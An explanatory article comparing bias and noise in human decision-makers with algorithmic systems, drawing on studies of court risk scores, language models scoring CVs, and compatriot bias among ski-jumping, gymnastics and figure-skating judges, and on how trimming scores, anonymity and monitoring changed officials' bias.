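# Bias in human judges and in algorithmic systems, and why the two are held to different standards

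## What bias, noise and accountability mean when people and machines judge

Referees, court judges and computer programs can all favour one person or group for reasons unrelated to the case they are deciding. How closely anyone checks for this bias depends partly on whether a person or a program makes the decision. In New York City, an employer may not rely on predictive software to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year. A hiring manager who screens the same applications without software needs no such test, because the rule covers only computer-based tools, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The ordinary laws against discrimination apply in both cases.

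Economists, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have all gathered evidence on decisions by people and machines, including sports score sheets, bail court records and the outputs of language models. But they use "bias" in different senses, and findings about human judges are often hard to compare with findings about software.

### Bias, noise and disparity

In statistics, bias is systematic error in one direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes random error, by contrast, as error that "balances out on the average". Psychologists also use "bias" for the habits of mind that produce systematic errors, such as anchoring, in which a number someone has just heard pulls their estimate towards it. US courts look for disparate treatment, in which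 a decision-maker treats a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and for disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more without sufficient justification.

For comparing people with machines, bias is most usefully defined as a systematic tilt in decisions for or against a person or group that the purpose of the decision does not justify. A judge who always keeps defendants in jail if they have skipped court before tilts against them systematically, but this is not bias, because it serves the purpose of a bail hearing.

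Noise is unwanted variation in judgments, as when similar cases get different decisions from different judges, or from the same judge on different days. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two different days. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

An invented example shows the difference between bias and noise. Two defendants, one from group A and one from group B, have committed the same offence in the same circumstances, and everyone agrees that 24 months is the right sentence. Five judges each sentence both defendants, and so does a formula.

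| | Sentences for A (months) | Sentences for B (months) | Average error for A | Average error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five judges | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Formula | 24 every time | 30 every time | 0 | +6 |

The panel is noisy but unbiased, while the formula has no noise but is biased against group B. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. For the judges, that comes to 72. For the formula, it is 0 for group A and 36 for group B, or 18 overall, so by the usual measure of accuracy the formula's error is a quarter of the judges'. Yet all of that error falls on group B, and it affects every member. Total error is therefore a poor guide to fairness, and much of the disagreement about machines comes from people who consider either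 the total error or who bears it, but not both.

The panel's average can also hide bias. If one judge adds six months for defendants from group B and another takes six months off, their biases cancel in the average, and the court appears only noisy although both judges are biased. When a whole court system uses a single formula, there is no opposite bias to offset any bias in the formula.

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. The formula above produces a disparity of six months, but unbiased sentencing can produce the same gap. Suppose a minor offence always earns 24 months and a serious one 48, and that a quarter of the defendants in group A but half of those in group B have committed the serious one. The average sentences are then 30 and 36 months. Someone who saw only the averages could not tell which situation produced them. Even when the sentencing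 is unbiased, the police may have charged group B more harshly.

Rules that mention no group can also be biased. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes how Toronto-area school boards filled their online classes in alphabetical order in 2020 and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. This disadvantage counts as bias because a surname's place in the alphabet has no bearing on who should get a teacher first, even though the boards applied the rule consistently and seem to have meant no harm. Stinson notes that the same ordering is harmless when it assigns people to exam halls with equally good desks.

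Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare this to looking at the back of a shooting target, where you can see how scattered the holes are without seeing the bull's-eye. In a "noise audit", an organisation gives the same realistic case to several employees who do the same job and compares their answers. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the figure was closer to 55%. To detect bias, researchers need either the right answer or a controlled comparison, such as two applications that are identical except for the name.

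### Who, or what, decides

Sports officials decide quickly and in front of an audience. Some, such as football referees, rule on whether something happened, while judges in gymnastics or figure skating score quality, often as a panel. Court judges set bail, pass sentence and decide asylum claims, usually with more time and a duty to give reasons.

An "algorithmic system" is any formula or model that scores or decides cases. Many of those used in courts produce a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. The simplest add up points. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, weighs nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026), the designers appear to have fitted a standard statistical model and rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier. COMPAS, a commercial product at the centre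 of a long dispute about race, seems to have a similarly simple additive structure, though its maker documents little of it. In a machine-learned model, by contrast, a computer finds the form of the rule in past data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one such tool in real use for criminal risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board, so much of the argument about "AI in the courtroom" concerns formulas simple enough to calculate by hand.

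Large language models, which generate text and can grade an essay or rank job applicants on request, are the newest systems used to make judgments, and they often score the same material differently. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, credited algorithms with no noise and potentially less bias. The claim about noise holds for a points-based score, which gives the same total for the same answers, but often fails for language models. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 unchanged CVs seven times with identical instructions. Their reference shortlist for each job was the five candidates with the best average scores. In a typical run, 30% of those candidates missed GPT-6 Luna's top five and 18% missed GPT-6.1 Sol's, partly because coarse scores produced ties.

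About 30% of GPT-6 Luna's shortlisted candidates drop out when the model is run again with nothing changed. When the researchers added a name or a line about gender, ethnicity or origin to a CV, between 25% and 50% dropped out, depending on the group. With this much noise, an auditor who ran the model only once could easily mistake noise for discrimination or miss real discrimination.

The same experiment included Laya, a model that returns probabilities instead of text and that gave identical results in all seven runs. The added details still pushed 12% to 24% of its shortlisted candidates out of the top five, and the figures were substantial for every group, including the reference groups. Laya is noiseless only in the narrow sense that the same input always gets the same answer, because it gave different answers to CVs that any sensible reader would have treated alike.

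Verdicts also vary with the choice of model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language models that grade texts, found that a model repeated its verdict 86% of the time at a common randomness setting, while different models disagreed on a sizeable share of items. Similarly, a defendant's outcome can depend on which judge the court's rota assigns.

### Base rates and two ways of being wrong

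Many of these decisions rest on a prediction, which can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a person wrongly predicted to have the outcome, such as a defendant marked "high risk" who would not have reoffended. A false negative is a person wrongly predicted not to have it, such as a defendant judged safe who went on to reoffend. The base rate is the proportion of people in a group who have the outcome.

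If 200 of 1,000 released defendants reoffend, the base rate is 20%. In this example, a tool flags 300 of the defendants, of whom 140 reoffend and 160 do not. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged, 160 out of 800, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were not flagged, 60 out of 200, or 30%. The denominator is easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* at one point divides false positives by the number of people flagged, which here would give 53%, the share of flags that are mistaken. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot in general equalise both the error rates and the share of mistaken flags, and the dispute over COMPAS grew out of that conflict.

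Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is less informative than it sounds. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

The two errors also trade off against each other, in human judgments as well as in software. A strict bail judge accepts more false positives to get fewer false negatives, and a lenient one does the reverse. Both may be equally good at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones. How many harmless people a court should jail to prevent one crime is a question of values, and a tool's designers also answer it when they choose the score at which "high risk" begins.

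Not every decision can be checked against the truth. A camera may show whether a ball was in or out. A bail decision depends on what a defendant will do if released, which can be observed only for the defendants the judge released. Researchers call this problem selective labels. There may be no correct length for a criminal sentence beyond what the law and other judges would say.

### Three questions about a tool

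Evidence that a risk score often errs is not enough to show that a court should drop it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people tend to conflate in such arguments: how well the tool predicts on its own, how it compares with an unaided human, and what happens to decisions when a human has the tool's advice.

They write the machine's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history, and the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for informative things that the machine never receives, such as an expression of remorse, and ε for distractions such as the judge's own fatigue. They call ε "noise", whereas Kahneman and his co-authors use that word for the scatter in outcomes, which ε partly causes. A judge may therefore predict better than the machine because of U or worse because of ε, and the two may also give the same facts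 different weights. The decision is a further step after the prediction, because a judge who sentences also considers deterrence and just punishment.

Whether a tool predicts better than chance, whether it predicts better than human judges, and whether it reduces judges' errors are separate questions. In one review, six pretrial instruments scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, so they did better than chance. Comparisons with human judges have given mixed results. In the first randomised field trial, judges went along with the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it.

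Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that a public agency choosing between a person and a program should consider only which works better, because the status quo is also a procedure with faults. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects a tool for being imperfect. It helps less when the program will advise a person rather than replace one, as in the courts that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi studied.

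### Accountability

Someone who accepts that a program errs less than a judge may still object that nobody answers for its errors. The public-administration scholar Bovens gave the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describing it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but they must be possible.

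Transparency alone does not ensure accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it. New York's hiring rule, for example, requires employers to publish a summary of each bias audit but does not require any specific action on the results. If an audit reveals a large gap between groups, any consequences have to come from discrimination law.

A trial judge fits Bovens's definition fairly well, because the judge is named, gives written reasons and can be overturned on appeal. But an appeal court reviews one ruling at a time, so a bias of a few months across hundreds of a judge's sentences may never come before it. With software, the first difficulty is identifying who is accountable. A program cannot answer for itself or suffer a penalty, so a person or an organisation has to. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022)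 describes how responsibility is obscured when many people have each built a part of the system ("many hands"), or when everyone blames the computer. Tracing a bias to a dataset does not settle who is responsible for it, since, as Stinson observes, where a bias sits in a system and who is responsible for it are separate matters.

### Where the treatment of people and machines can differ

A double standard means asking more of one kind of decision-maker than of another for the same decision, which may or may not be justified. It can arise in measurement, in the rules authorities impose, and in public reaction.

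Bias is easier to measure in machines than in people. Researchers can give a program thousands of altered CVs overnight, whereas a human recruiter would tire, remember the earlier versions or guess the purpose. To study people, researchers mostly depend on archives, where no two cases are quite alike, or on experiments with made-up cases. Machine bias may therefore look better documented simply because it is easier to test. Using methods designed for people on machines, or the reverse, is also risky. Birhane warns in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that psychological tests for human bias can mislead when researchers apply them to algorithms.

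Rules can treat people and software differently even when the evidence about both is the same. New York's audit requirement applies to software tools, so it would not cover managers even if they were found to be more biased than the software.

Schwartz and colleagues report a widespread public view that AI needs a "higher ethical standard" than other forms of technology, but this does not show how people rank AI against a human judge. In several experiments that compared machines with humans directly, psychologists found less outrage at a machine that discriminates than at a person who does. People may want stricter rules for a hiring program and still feel angrier at a prejudiced manager.

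## What scoring records show about bias among sports judges

Several judges mark every performance in ski jumping, gymnastics and figure skating, so each judge's score can be compared with the others'. Criminal sentencing doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody learns what another judge would have given the same defendant. Schneemann, Scholten and Deutscher explain in *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias* (2018) that five judges watch each ski jump from the same spot beside the hill and mark its style at the same time. If one of them regularly gives jumpers from a certain country more points than the other four do, the quality of the jumps cannot explain the difference.

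Most of this research concerns compatriot bias, the extra points a judge gives to athletes from the judge's own country. In basketball, usually only one official calls each foul, so there is no comparable record, and researchers who study racial bias among referees have to use other methods.

### Comparing a judge with the rest of the panel

In a hypothetical example of the calculation, a judge from country A and four judges from other countries each score three athletes out of 10.

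| Athlete's country | Judge from A | Other four judges | Average of the other four | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.6, 8.7, 8.7, 8.8 | 8.7 | +0.3 |
| F | 8.2 | 8.0, 8.1, 8.1, 8.2 | 8.1 | +0.1 |
| G | 7.6 | 7.4, 7.5, 7.5, 7.6 | 7.5 | +0.1 |

The judge from A gave the athlete from A a 9.0, which was 0.3 above the other judges' marks. The high mark does not show bias by itself, since the other judges also thought this athlete was the best of the three. But the judge from A is slightly lenient with everyone, and scored the two foreign athletes 0.1 above the panel. Subtracting that leniency leaves a compatriot bias of 0.2.

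Judges often disagree, so a gap of 0.2 on one performance could easily be noise. Researchers therefore run the same calculation as a regression on thousands of marks, with a separate baseline for every performance and a separate leniency for every judge. Leaving out the leniency can badly distort the result. Braeunig (2025), in *National bias in international sports judging*, reviewed 34 studies that tested for compatriot bias and found that half had not corrected for leniency. The twelve that used regression and corrected for leniency consistently found compatriot bias, though not in every discipline.

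Even a careful version of this method measures only disagreement among judges. If all five judges added half a point for the athlete from A because she is famous, every difference in the table would stay the same. Collusion can also hide bias. Suppose one of the foreign judges has promised to help the athlete from A and raises the lowest mark from 8.6 to 8.8. The average of the other four rises to 8.75, and the estimated bias of the judge from A falls from 0.2 to 0.15, even though the athlete has received more undeserved help.

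An honest judge can look biased when other judges on the panel collude. In BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* (2018), one skating judge described panels on which five or six members had agreed in advance how to mark a team. Anyone who stayed out of the deal "can look like they're biased when in fact they are not".

### Ski jumping and figure skating

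The foreign judges' marks can reveal some of what a simple comparison misses. If they mark an athlete differently when one of the athlete's compatriots is on the panel, they are probably reacting to the compatriot. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, the economist Zitzewitz (2006) looked for such reactions in two winter sports and found that judges in one sport reacted in the opposite way to judges in the other.

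Judges in ski jumping and figure skating gave their compatriots higher marks than the rest of the panel did. In ski jumping, the other four judges then marked the same jumper very slightly down, which left the jumper no better or worse off, as Eric Zitzewitz explains in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014). In figure skating, the other judges marked the skater up too, and their marks accounted for most of the benefit of having a compatriot on the panel. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* reports his estimate that, with both effects combined, skaters at the 2002 Winter Olympics finished about two places higher if a judge from their country was on the panel.

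Zitzewitz reads the skating pattern as vote trading, in which judges agree to favour each other's athletes. This seemed plausible after the 2002 Games, where a French judge was accused of trading her vote in the pairs event and later suspended. But foreign judges might also move towards a biased colleague because they dislike standing out. Zitzewitz's best evidence against this explanation is that skaters also gained when a compatriot was judging a different event, so their own judges had no biased colleague to follow. Even so, Braeunig's review found only one study that had tested for vote trading with scoring data, a later one by Zitzewitz. Because the judges in those records were anonymous, the study could not separate vote trading from ordinary compatriot bias. Their combined effect was no larger than many estimates of compatriot bias alone.

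Zitzewitz also found that biased judges were less likely than their colleagues to be picked for the Olympics in ski jumping, where the international federation chose the judges, but more likely in figure skating, where the national federations did. A national federation has an obvious reason to pick judges who will help its skaters. However, two sports are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

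Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022), in *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, returned to ski jumping with a far larger dataset of 76,775 marks from all 203 World Cup, World Championship and Olympic competitions from the 2010/11 season to 2016/17. They found that judges still favoured their compatriots, though the size of the bias varied greatly by country. Among the twelve countries with the most data, only Norwegian and Finnish judges did not favour their own jumpers, while Russian judges gave theirs an extra 0.22 points on average, according to Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations*.

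An average bonus of 0.22 points for compatriots is small on a 20-point scale, but large relative to how much judges usually disagree. Their marks for the same jump have a standard deviation of only 0.3. Because judges mark in half-point steps, adding half a point to 44% of compatriots' jumps would produce an average bonus of 0.22. Some of this bonus does not affect the result, because the highest and lowest of the five marks do not count.

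Zitzewitz reported that the other judges in ski jumping compensate for a judge's bias toward a compatriot, but Krumer and colleagues found no significant difference in the marks those judges gave to jumpers with a compatriot on the panel. These jumpers are often also competing in front of a home crowd, because the host country normally supplies a judge. Braeunig notes that judges' apparent reactions to one another shrink considerably once researchers account for home advantage. So although compatriot bias in ski jumping is well established, it remains uncertain whether the other judges cancel it out.

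### Gymnastics, and the choice of yardstick

A tenth of a point means more in some performances than in others. Gymnastics judges agree closely about excellent routines and much less about mediocre ones. In men's artistic gymnastics, the typical error is about 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 and 0.09 for one worth 9.5. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, built this into their model. In slightly simplified form, it is:

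mark = panel median + (leniency + b × compatriot + r × rival) × typical error + random error

"Compatriot" equals 1 if the judge and the gymnast come from the same country and 0 otherwise. "Rival" equals 1 if the gymnast ranks directly above or below one of the judge's compatriots. Both b and r are multiples of the typical error, so b = 0.5 means that judges add half a typical error to their compatriots' scores. The data came from 21 international and continental competitions, including the 2016 Olympics.

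| Discipline | Compatriot bias, all gymnasts | Compatriot bias, top eight in finals |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trampoline | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

Judges did not significantly mark down their compatriots' closest rivals in any discipline, but their bias toward compatriots sometimes affected the results. In the all-around finals, where it is hard to avoid having judges mark gymnasts from their own country, removing those marks changed the ranking in 42% of cases but changed the medallists only once.

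Heiniger and Mercier conclude from the higher figures for finalists that judges "bend the rules further when it counts". The increase is partly due to their unit of measurement, the typical judging error, which is smaller for better routines. In men's artistic gymnastics, a bias of 0.43 typical errors on a routine worth 8.5 is about 0.09 points, while 0.68 typical errors on a routine worth 9.5 is about 0.06. A judge who always added the same tenth of a point would therefore appear more biased in finals. That tenth is more likely to decide a medal in a final, but the higher figure does not show that the judge was trying harder to cheat.

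National averages can also hide differences between individual judges. In men's artistic gymnastics, South Korean judges had an average bias of 0.71 and Dutch judges −0.12, but both countries had good and bad judges, and a few extreme individuals accounted for part of the difference. Krumer and colleagues found that ski-jumping judges from countries with a reputation for corruption showed more bias toward compatriots, but Braeunig reports that Heiniger and Mercier later found no such link in gymnastics.

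Across the studies that report comparable units, Braeunig puts compatriot bias at 13% to 50% of the standard deviation of judges' marks for the same performance. The bias is therefore usually smaller than the ordinary disagreement between judges but, unlike that disagreement, it consistently favours the same athletes.

### The 2026 Olympic ice dance final

In February 2026, the French couple Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron won Olympic gold in ice dance, beating the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates by 1.43 points over two dances. In the second, the free dance, the French judge Jezabel Dabouis scored the French couple 7.71 points above the Americans, by far the widest gap in their favour among the nine judges, according to Newser's *Figure Skating Has a Judging Controversy*.

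The Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026) that the Americans would have won without Dabouis's marks. The free dance alone can hardly account for that, because leaving out a gap of 7.71 points in a plain average of nine judges would have cut the French lead by less than one point. The actual scoring also discards the highest and lowest marks for each element. But Dabouis had also favoured the French couple by a wide margin in the first dance.

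The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, stood by the result. It said that a range of scores is normal on any panel, that several mechanisms reduce the effect of such differences, and that it had "full confidence in the scores given". Judges do disagree, and with so many of them at an Olympics, one has to have the widest gap. A single score is weak evidence of bias if people noticed it only because it was unusual.

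If the judges were only disagreeing in the ordinary way, however, they should score their own country's skaters below the panel average about as often as above it. Akabas, a journalist at Sportico, checked this for the skating events at the same Games. In the free dance, 15 ice dance couples had a judge from their own country, and 14 of them received an above-average score from that judge. In the short programs of all the events, 30 of 36 judges favoured their own skaters. The average advantage was 1.93 points in the short programs and 3.34 in the long ones.

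Sauertieg gives further figures from this analysis in *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics*. Judges scored 100 routines by skaters from their own country. They gave the highest score on the panel in 27 of those routines and the lowest in only two. With nine judges on a panel and no bias, each figure should be about 11. The normal range of scores that the ISU cites does not explain this imbalance.

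Akabas found that judges commonly favoured their own country's skaters, and an American judge who did the same would have offset part of the French advantage. But Dabouis's gap between the two couples was more than six points wider than the official one, nearly twice the average boost judges gave their own country's skaters in a long program. Her marks at a competition in December 2025 also raised questions. She placed the Americans only narrowly ahead, although the French couple had two deductions in the free dance, including one for a fall.

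BuzzFeed News and NBC Boston both reported that skating judges favor skaters from their own country, but the size of the bias depends on how it is calculated. BuzzFeed News compared judges with the rest of their panels over more than 1,600 performances in 2016 and 2017 and found that they gave skaters from their own country an average advantage of 3.4 points. For the 2018 Olympics, BuzzFeed News (2018) found an average of 3.9 points. NBC Boston (2018), using scores reviewed by NBC News and Zitzewitz from most of the same Games, reported a typical advantage of about five to seven points. Averages in points also depend on which performances are included, because final scores can range from the 40s to above 220 depending on the program.

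### Deliberate favouritism or shared taste

People disagree about whether judges favor athletes from their own country on purpose. The international equestrian federation has called this bias in dressage "a simple nationalistic attitude". Others think that many judges sincerely believe their compatriots were better. Judges and athletes from the same country grow up in the same clubs and learn the same ideas of good style, and the judges often advise the athletes in training. Familiarity may also raise scores. In experiments that Braeunig describes, gymnastics judges tended to give higher marks to performances they had seen before, even when they did not consciously remember them.

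A middle possibility is that a judge who hesitates between two marks always gives a compatriot the higher one and chooses at random for everyone else. This would raise compatriots' marks by about half a scoring step on average, which is close to what two researchers found in Olympic figure skating. No single mark would seem wrong, and the bias would appear only when many marks were taken together.

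Braeunig (2025), in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, tested whether a shared national upbringing leads judges to favour compatriots by comparing figure skating with snowboarding at the 2022 Olympics. If it does, the bias should be larger in skating, because skaters and their judges rise through national clubs and federations, whereas snowboarders travel and learn from an international community. Braeunig analysed 25,164 marks by 46 skating judges and eight snowboarding judges. Skating judges gave compatriots an extra 0.27 points per element on a scale from −5 to +5, and snowboarding judges gave them an extra 0.36 on a scale of 100. On a common scale, the bias was 0.12 in skating and 0.01 in snowboarding.

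The result fits the hypothesis but does not favour it much over the alternatives. National federations nominate skating judges, while the international federation appoints snowboarding judges, so Zitzewitz's explanation predicts the same difference. Braeunig acknowledges this problem and notes that scoring is also more complex in skating. The common scale is another weakness because it divides the bias by the spread of all marks in the sport, which was about 28 points in snowboarding, where a fall can ruin a run. Dividing by the judges' disagreement about the same run, as other researchers do, could make the snowboarding bias look much larger.

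Schneemann and colleagues found another pattern that could reflect upbringing. In 14,180 ski-jumping marks from two seasons, compatriot bias grew with the judge's age and was nearly absent among judges younger than about 30 to 35. Younger judges may have grown up in a more international sport, but they also have longer careers ahead of them and so more to lose from a reputation for bias. The published version, *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias*, by Scholten, Schneemann and Deutscher, adds that judges preferred jumpers from culturally similar countries. Favoring those jumpers wins the judge's own country no medals, but shared taste would explain it well, and so would fellow feeling.

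To test whether bias is intentional, researchers usually look at whether it changes with the stakes. A judge's taste should be the same in a minor qualifying round and an Olympic final, but a judge who cheats has reason to do so when the result matters most. Zitzewitz found that judges seemed to vary their bias with the stakes and with how closely people were watching. Of the 12 studies on this question in Braeunig's review, eight reported signs of such strategic marking, but most of them compared the sizes of the estimates without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. One ski-jumping study found no increase in bias at critical jumps. Even a real increase would not prove intent, because the excitement of a final can affect a judge's marks without any planning.

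The strongest evidence that the bias is intentional comes from insiders. A former member of an ISU committee that monitors judges told BuzzFeed News that he or she used to rank compatriots one place higher when judging. Other officials described collusion and lobbying, and a former US national-level skater said that a federation could replace a judge whose marks it disliked. These accounts show that some judges are knowingly biased, but not how many, and the sources were often anonymous.

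BuzzFeed News also identified 27 judges, out of more than 200, who favored skaters from their own country so consistently that the probability of it happening by chance was less than 1 in 100,000. Luck doesn't explain those records, but a strong and sincere preference for the home country's skating style could. Some of the 27 had a reputation among officials for fairness.

The International Skating Union (ISU) has punished judges without settling whether their bias was deliberate. At the 2018 Olympics, a Chinese judge named Chen scored the Chinese skater Jin Boyang 25 points above the panel average in the men's free skate. The ISU suspended Chen for two years, as BuzzFeed News reported, and wrote in its decision that there was "no doubt that she preferred the Chinese skater". Marks can show a preference whatever the reason for it, and the reason makes no difference to the skaters who lose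 places. It matters more for prevention, since the threat of a ban may restrain a judge who is cheating but gives little guidance to one who honestly thinks the marks are right.

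## What happens to officials' bias when they are monitored, constrained or replaced by machines

Sports federations sometimes change how they count judges' marks, or how closely they watch referees, while the same officials keep doing the same job. Each change is a rough natural experiment on accountability. If officials become less biased when someone is likely to notice, they can control at least part of their bias. But other things usually changed at the same time, and the biases are so small that even tens of thousands of decisions may not be enough to show whether they shrank.

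### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

In freeski halfpipe, skiers perform tricks along a large channel of snow, and each judge gives the whole run a score out of 100. Before the 2018/19 season, the result was the average of five judges' scores. Since then, panels have usually had six judges, and the highest and lowest scores are dropped, which statisticians call trimming.

Trimming extreme scores limits what a biased judge can achieve, but a discarded score can still raise the result. The table's top row comes from a real score sheet reproduced in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026). The other rows show what would have happened if the judge who gave 92 had exaggerated.

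| | Six scores | Plain average | Average after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual scores | 90, 90, 92, 93, 93, 94 | 92.00 | 92.00 |
| The 92 becomes 94 | 90, 90, 93, 93, 94, 94 | 92.33 | 92.50 |
| The 92 becomes 99 | 90, 90, 93, 93, 94, 99 | 93.17 | 92.50 |

Trimming removes the 99 instead of the 94, so the 94 now counts and the result rises by half a point. Going above 94 adds nothing more. A modest exaggeration even raises the result slightly more with trimming than without it, because the average is taken over four scores instead of six.

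A judge who cared only about helping a compatriot would therefore still exaggerate the score. But the official results show dropped scores crossed out, and judges whose marks for compatriots are often crossed out may damage their reputation. It is unclear from theory which motive is stronger, so Krumer and colleagues examined 29,383 scores from World Cups, World Championships and Olympics between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons.

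Before the change, judges scored their compatriots higher than the rest of the panel did, by 0.43 points in men's competitions and 0.58 in women's. Afterwards, they scored them 0.10 points lower than the rest of the panel in men's competitions and 0.21 higher in women's. Before the change, judges also gave compatriots the panel's highest score in 28% of runs, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased judge on a panel of five. Afterwards, with six judges on the panel, the share fell to 19.4% for men and 21.2% for women, compared with an expected 16.7%.

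The statistical evidence for the drop in bias is weak for men and women combined. After accounting for each judge's leniency, the bias fell from 0.365 points to 0.125. Only the earlier figure is clearly different from zero, and the drop of 0.240 points, with a standard error of 0.168, could be due to chance. In men's finals the bias fell from 0.635 to 0.105, which is unlikely to be chance, while in women's finals it barely changed, from 0.477 to 0.468.

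Adding a sixth judge may also have reduced bias. Krumer and colleagues show that if the other judges scored as before, the addition could cut measured bias by at most 20%, whereas the measured bias actually fell by about two-thirds. But the larger panel could also have changed judges' incentives, because each judge has less influence and more colleagues to stand out from. From about 2019/20, software also warned the head judge of extreme gaps between scores. Snowboard halfpipe has always used trimming, so its records might have shown whether judges were becoming less biased anyway, but the study covers only freeski. Ski-jumping judges favour their compatriots under the same rule, so trimming alone does not eliminate bias.

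### Hiding who gave which score

After the vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union made figure skating judging less transparent by no longer publishing which judge had given which mark. It argued that a judge who had promised a vote could then break the promise without anyone finding out. Opponents, including the US skating federation, replied that outsiders would no longer be able to catch biased judges. Both effects are plausible, so anonymity could have either reduced bias or increased it.

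Without names, researchers could no longer compare a judge with the rest of the panel. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, instead compared skaters with themselves. In simplified form, the model is:

score = b × compatriot on the panel + skater's usual level + leniency of the round + random error

Here b is the whole benefit of having a compatriot on the panel, including any help from the other judges.

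Skaters might also perform better at events where they have a compatriot judge, for instance because those events are closer to home. Zitzewitz checked this with later data from the scoring system that skating adopted from 2003, in which a separate technical panel sets each program's difficulty value and fixed rules determine the deductions for falls. The judges' subjective marks varied with the presence of a compatriot judge, but the difficulty values and fall deductions did not.

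Zitzewitz compared 2,976 performances from before the scandal with 3,678 from the two seasons after it, when judges were anonymous but still used the old scoring system. The benefit of having a compatriot judge was about 20% larger under anonymity. The increase was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that anonymity reduced the bias. Panels had grown from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted each judge's influence.

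Vote trading seems to have survived too. In the data from 2003 to 2009, a compatriot on the skater's panel raised the judged marks by 0.39 points, and a compatriot judging a different discipline at the same event raised them by 0.09.

The ISU removed names from some score sheets it had already published. This could not affect how anyone had judged, and Zitzewitz suspects that the ISU partly wanted to reduce the appearance of corruption. The ISU ended anonymous judging in 2016, and reporters soon found that named judges were still favouring their own skaters. Publishing the marks lets outsiders detect bias but does not oblige a federation to act on what they find, as the ISU's response to the 2026 ice dance final showed.

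### Cameras behind home plate

When a baseball batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike, which helps the pitcher, or a ball, which helps the batter. In 2003, Major League Baseball used a camera system called QuesTec to check these calls in 11 of its 30 ballparks. An umpire whose calls differed from QuesTec's more than 10% of the time was reviewed further, and a poor rating could keep the umpire from being promoted or working post-season games.

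Umpires rotate through the ballparks, so nearly all of them worked both with and without the cameras in the same season. This makes for a better experiment than comparing earlier years with later ones. In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2007) used this rotation to study whether pitchers got more strikes from umpires of their own race or ethnicity, using 1.13 million called pitches from 2004 to 2006.

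Across all ballparks, a match raised the chance of a strike by 0.27 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In ballparks without cameras, a match raised it by 0.63 points, which was significant. In ballparks with cameras, a match lowered it by 0.35 points, which was not. The favouritism also appeared at poorly attended games but not at well-attended ones, and only on pitches that could not end the batter's turn. By the paper's figures, a team's pitchers throw about 80 called pitches a game, so an increase of 0.63 points means one extra strike every two games.

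Pitchers may also respond to the bias. The published version of *Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) reports that pitchers who expected an unfavourable umpire threw more pitches over the middle of the plate. Those pitches leave the umpire less discretion but are easier to hit, so the pitcher's record gets worse even if every call is correct.

The published version also covers two more seasons. According to a press release from SMU, the university where Sulaeman worked, minority pitchers in ballparks without cameras had a 0.63% higher chance of a called strike when the umpire matched their race. In ballparks with cameras, their chance was 1.03% lower when the umpire matched their race. This reversal is puzzling because making umpires more accurate should only reduce favouritism to zero. Parsons and his co-authors had speculated in the working paper that umpires overcompensate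 when they know someone is checking, but a quirk of the data or the model might also produce the reversal.

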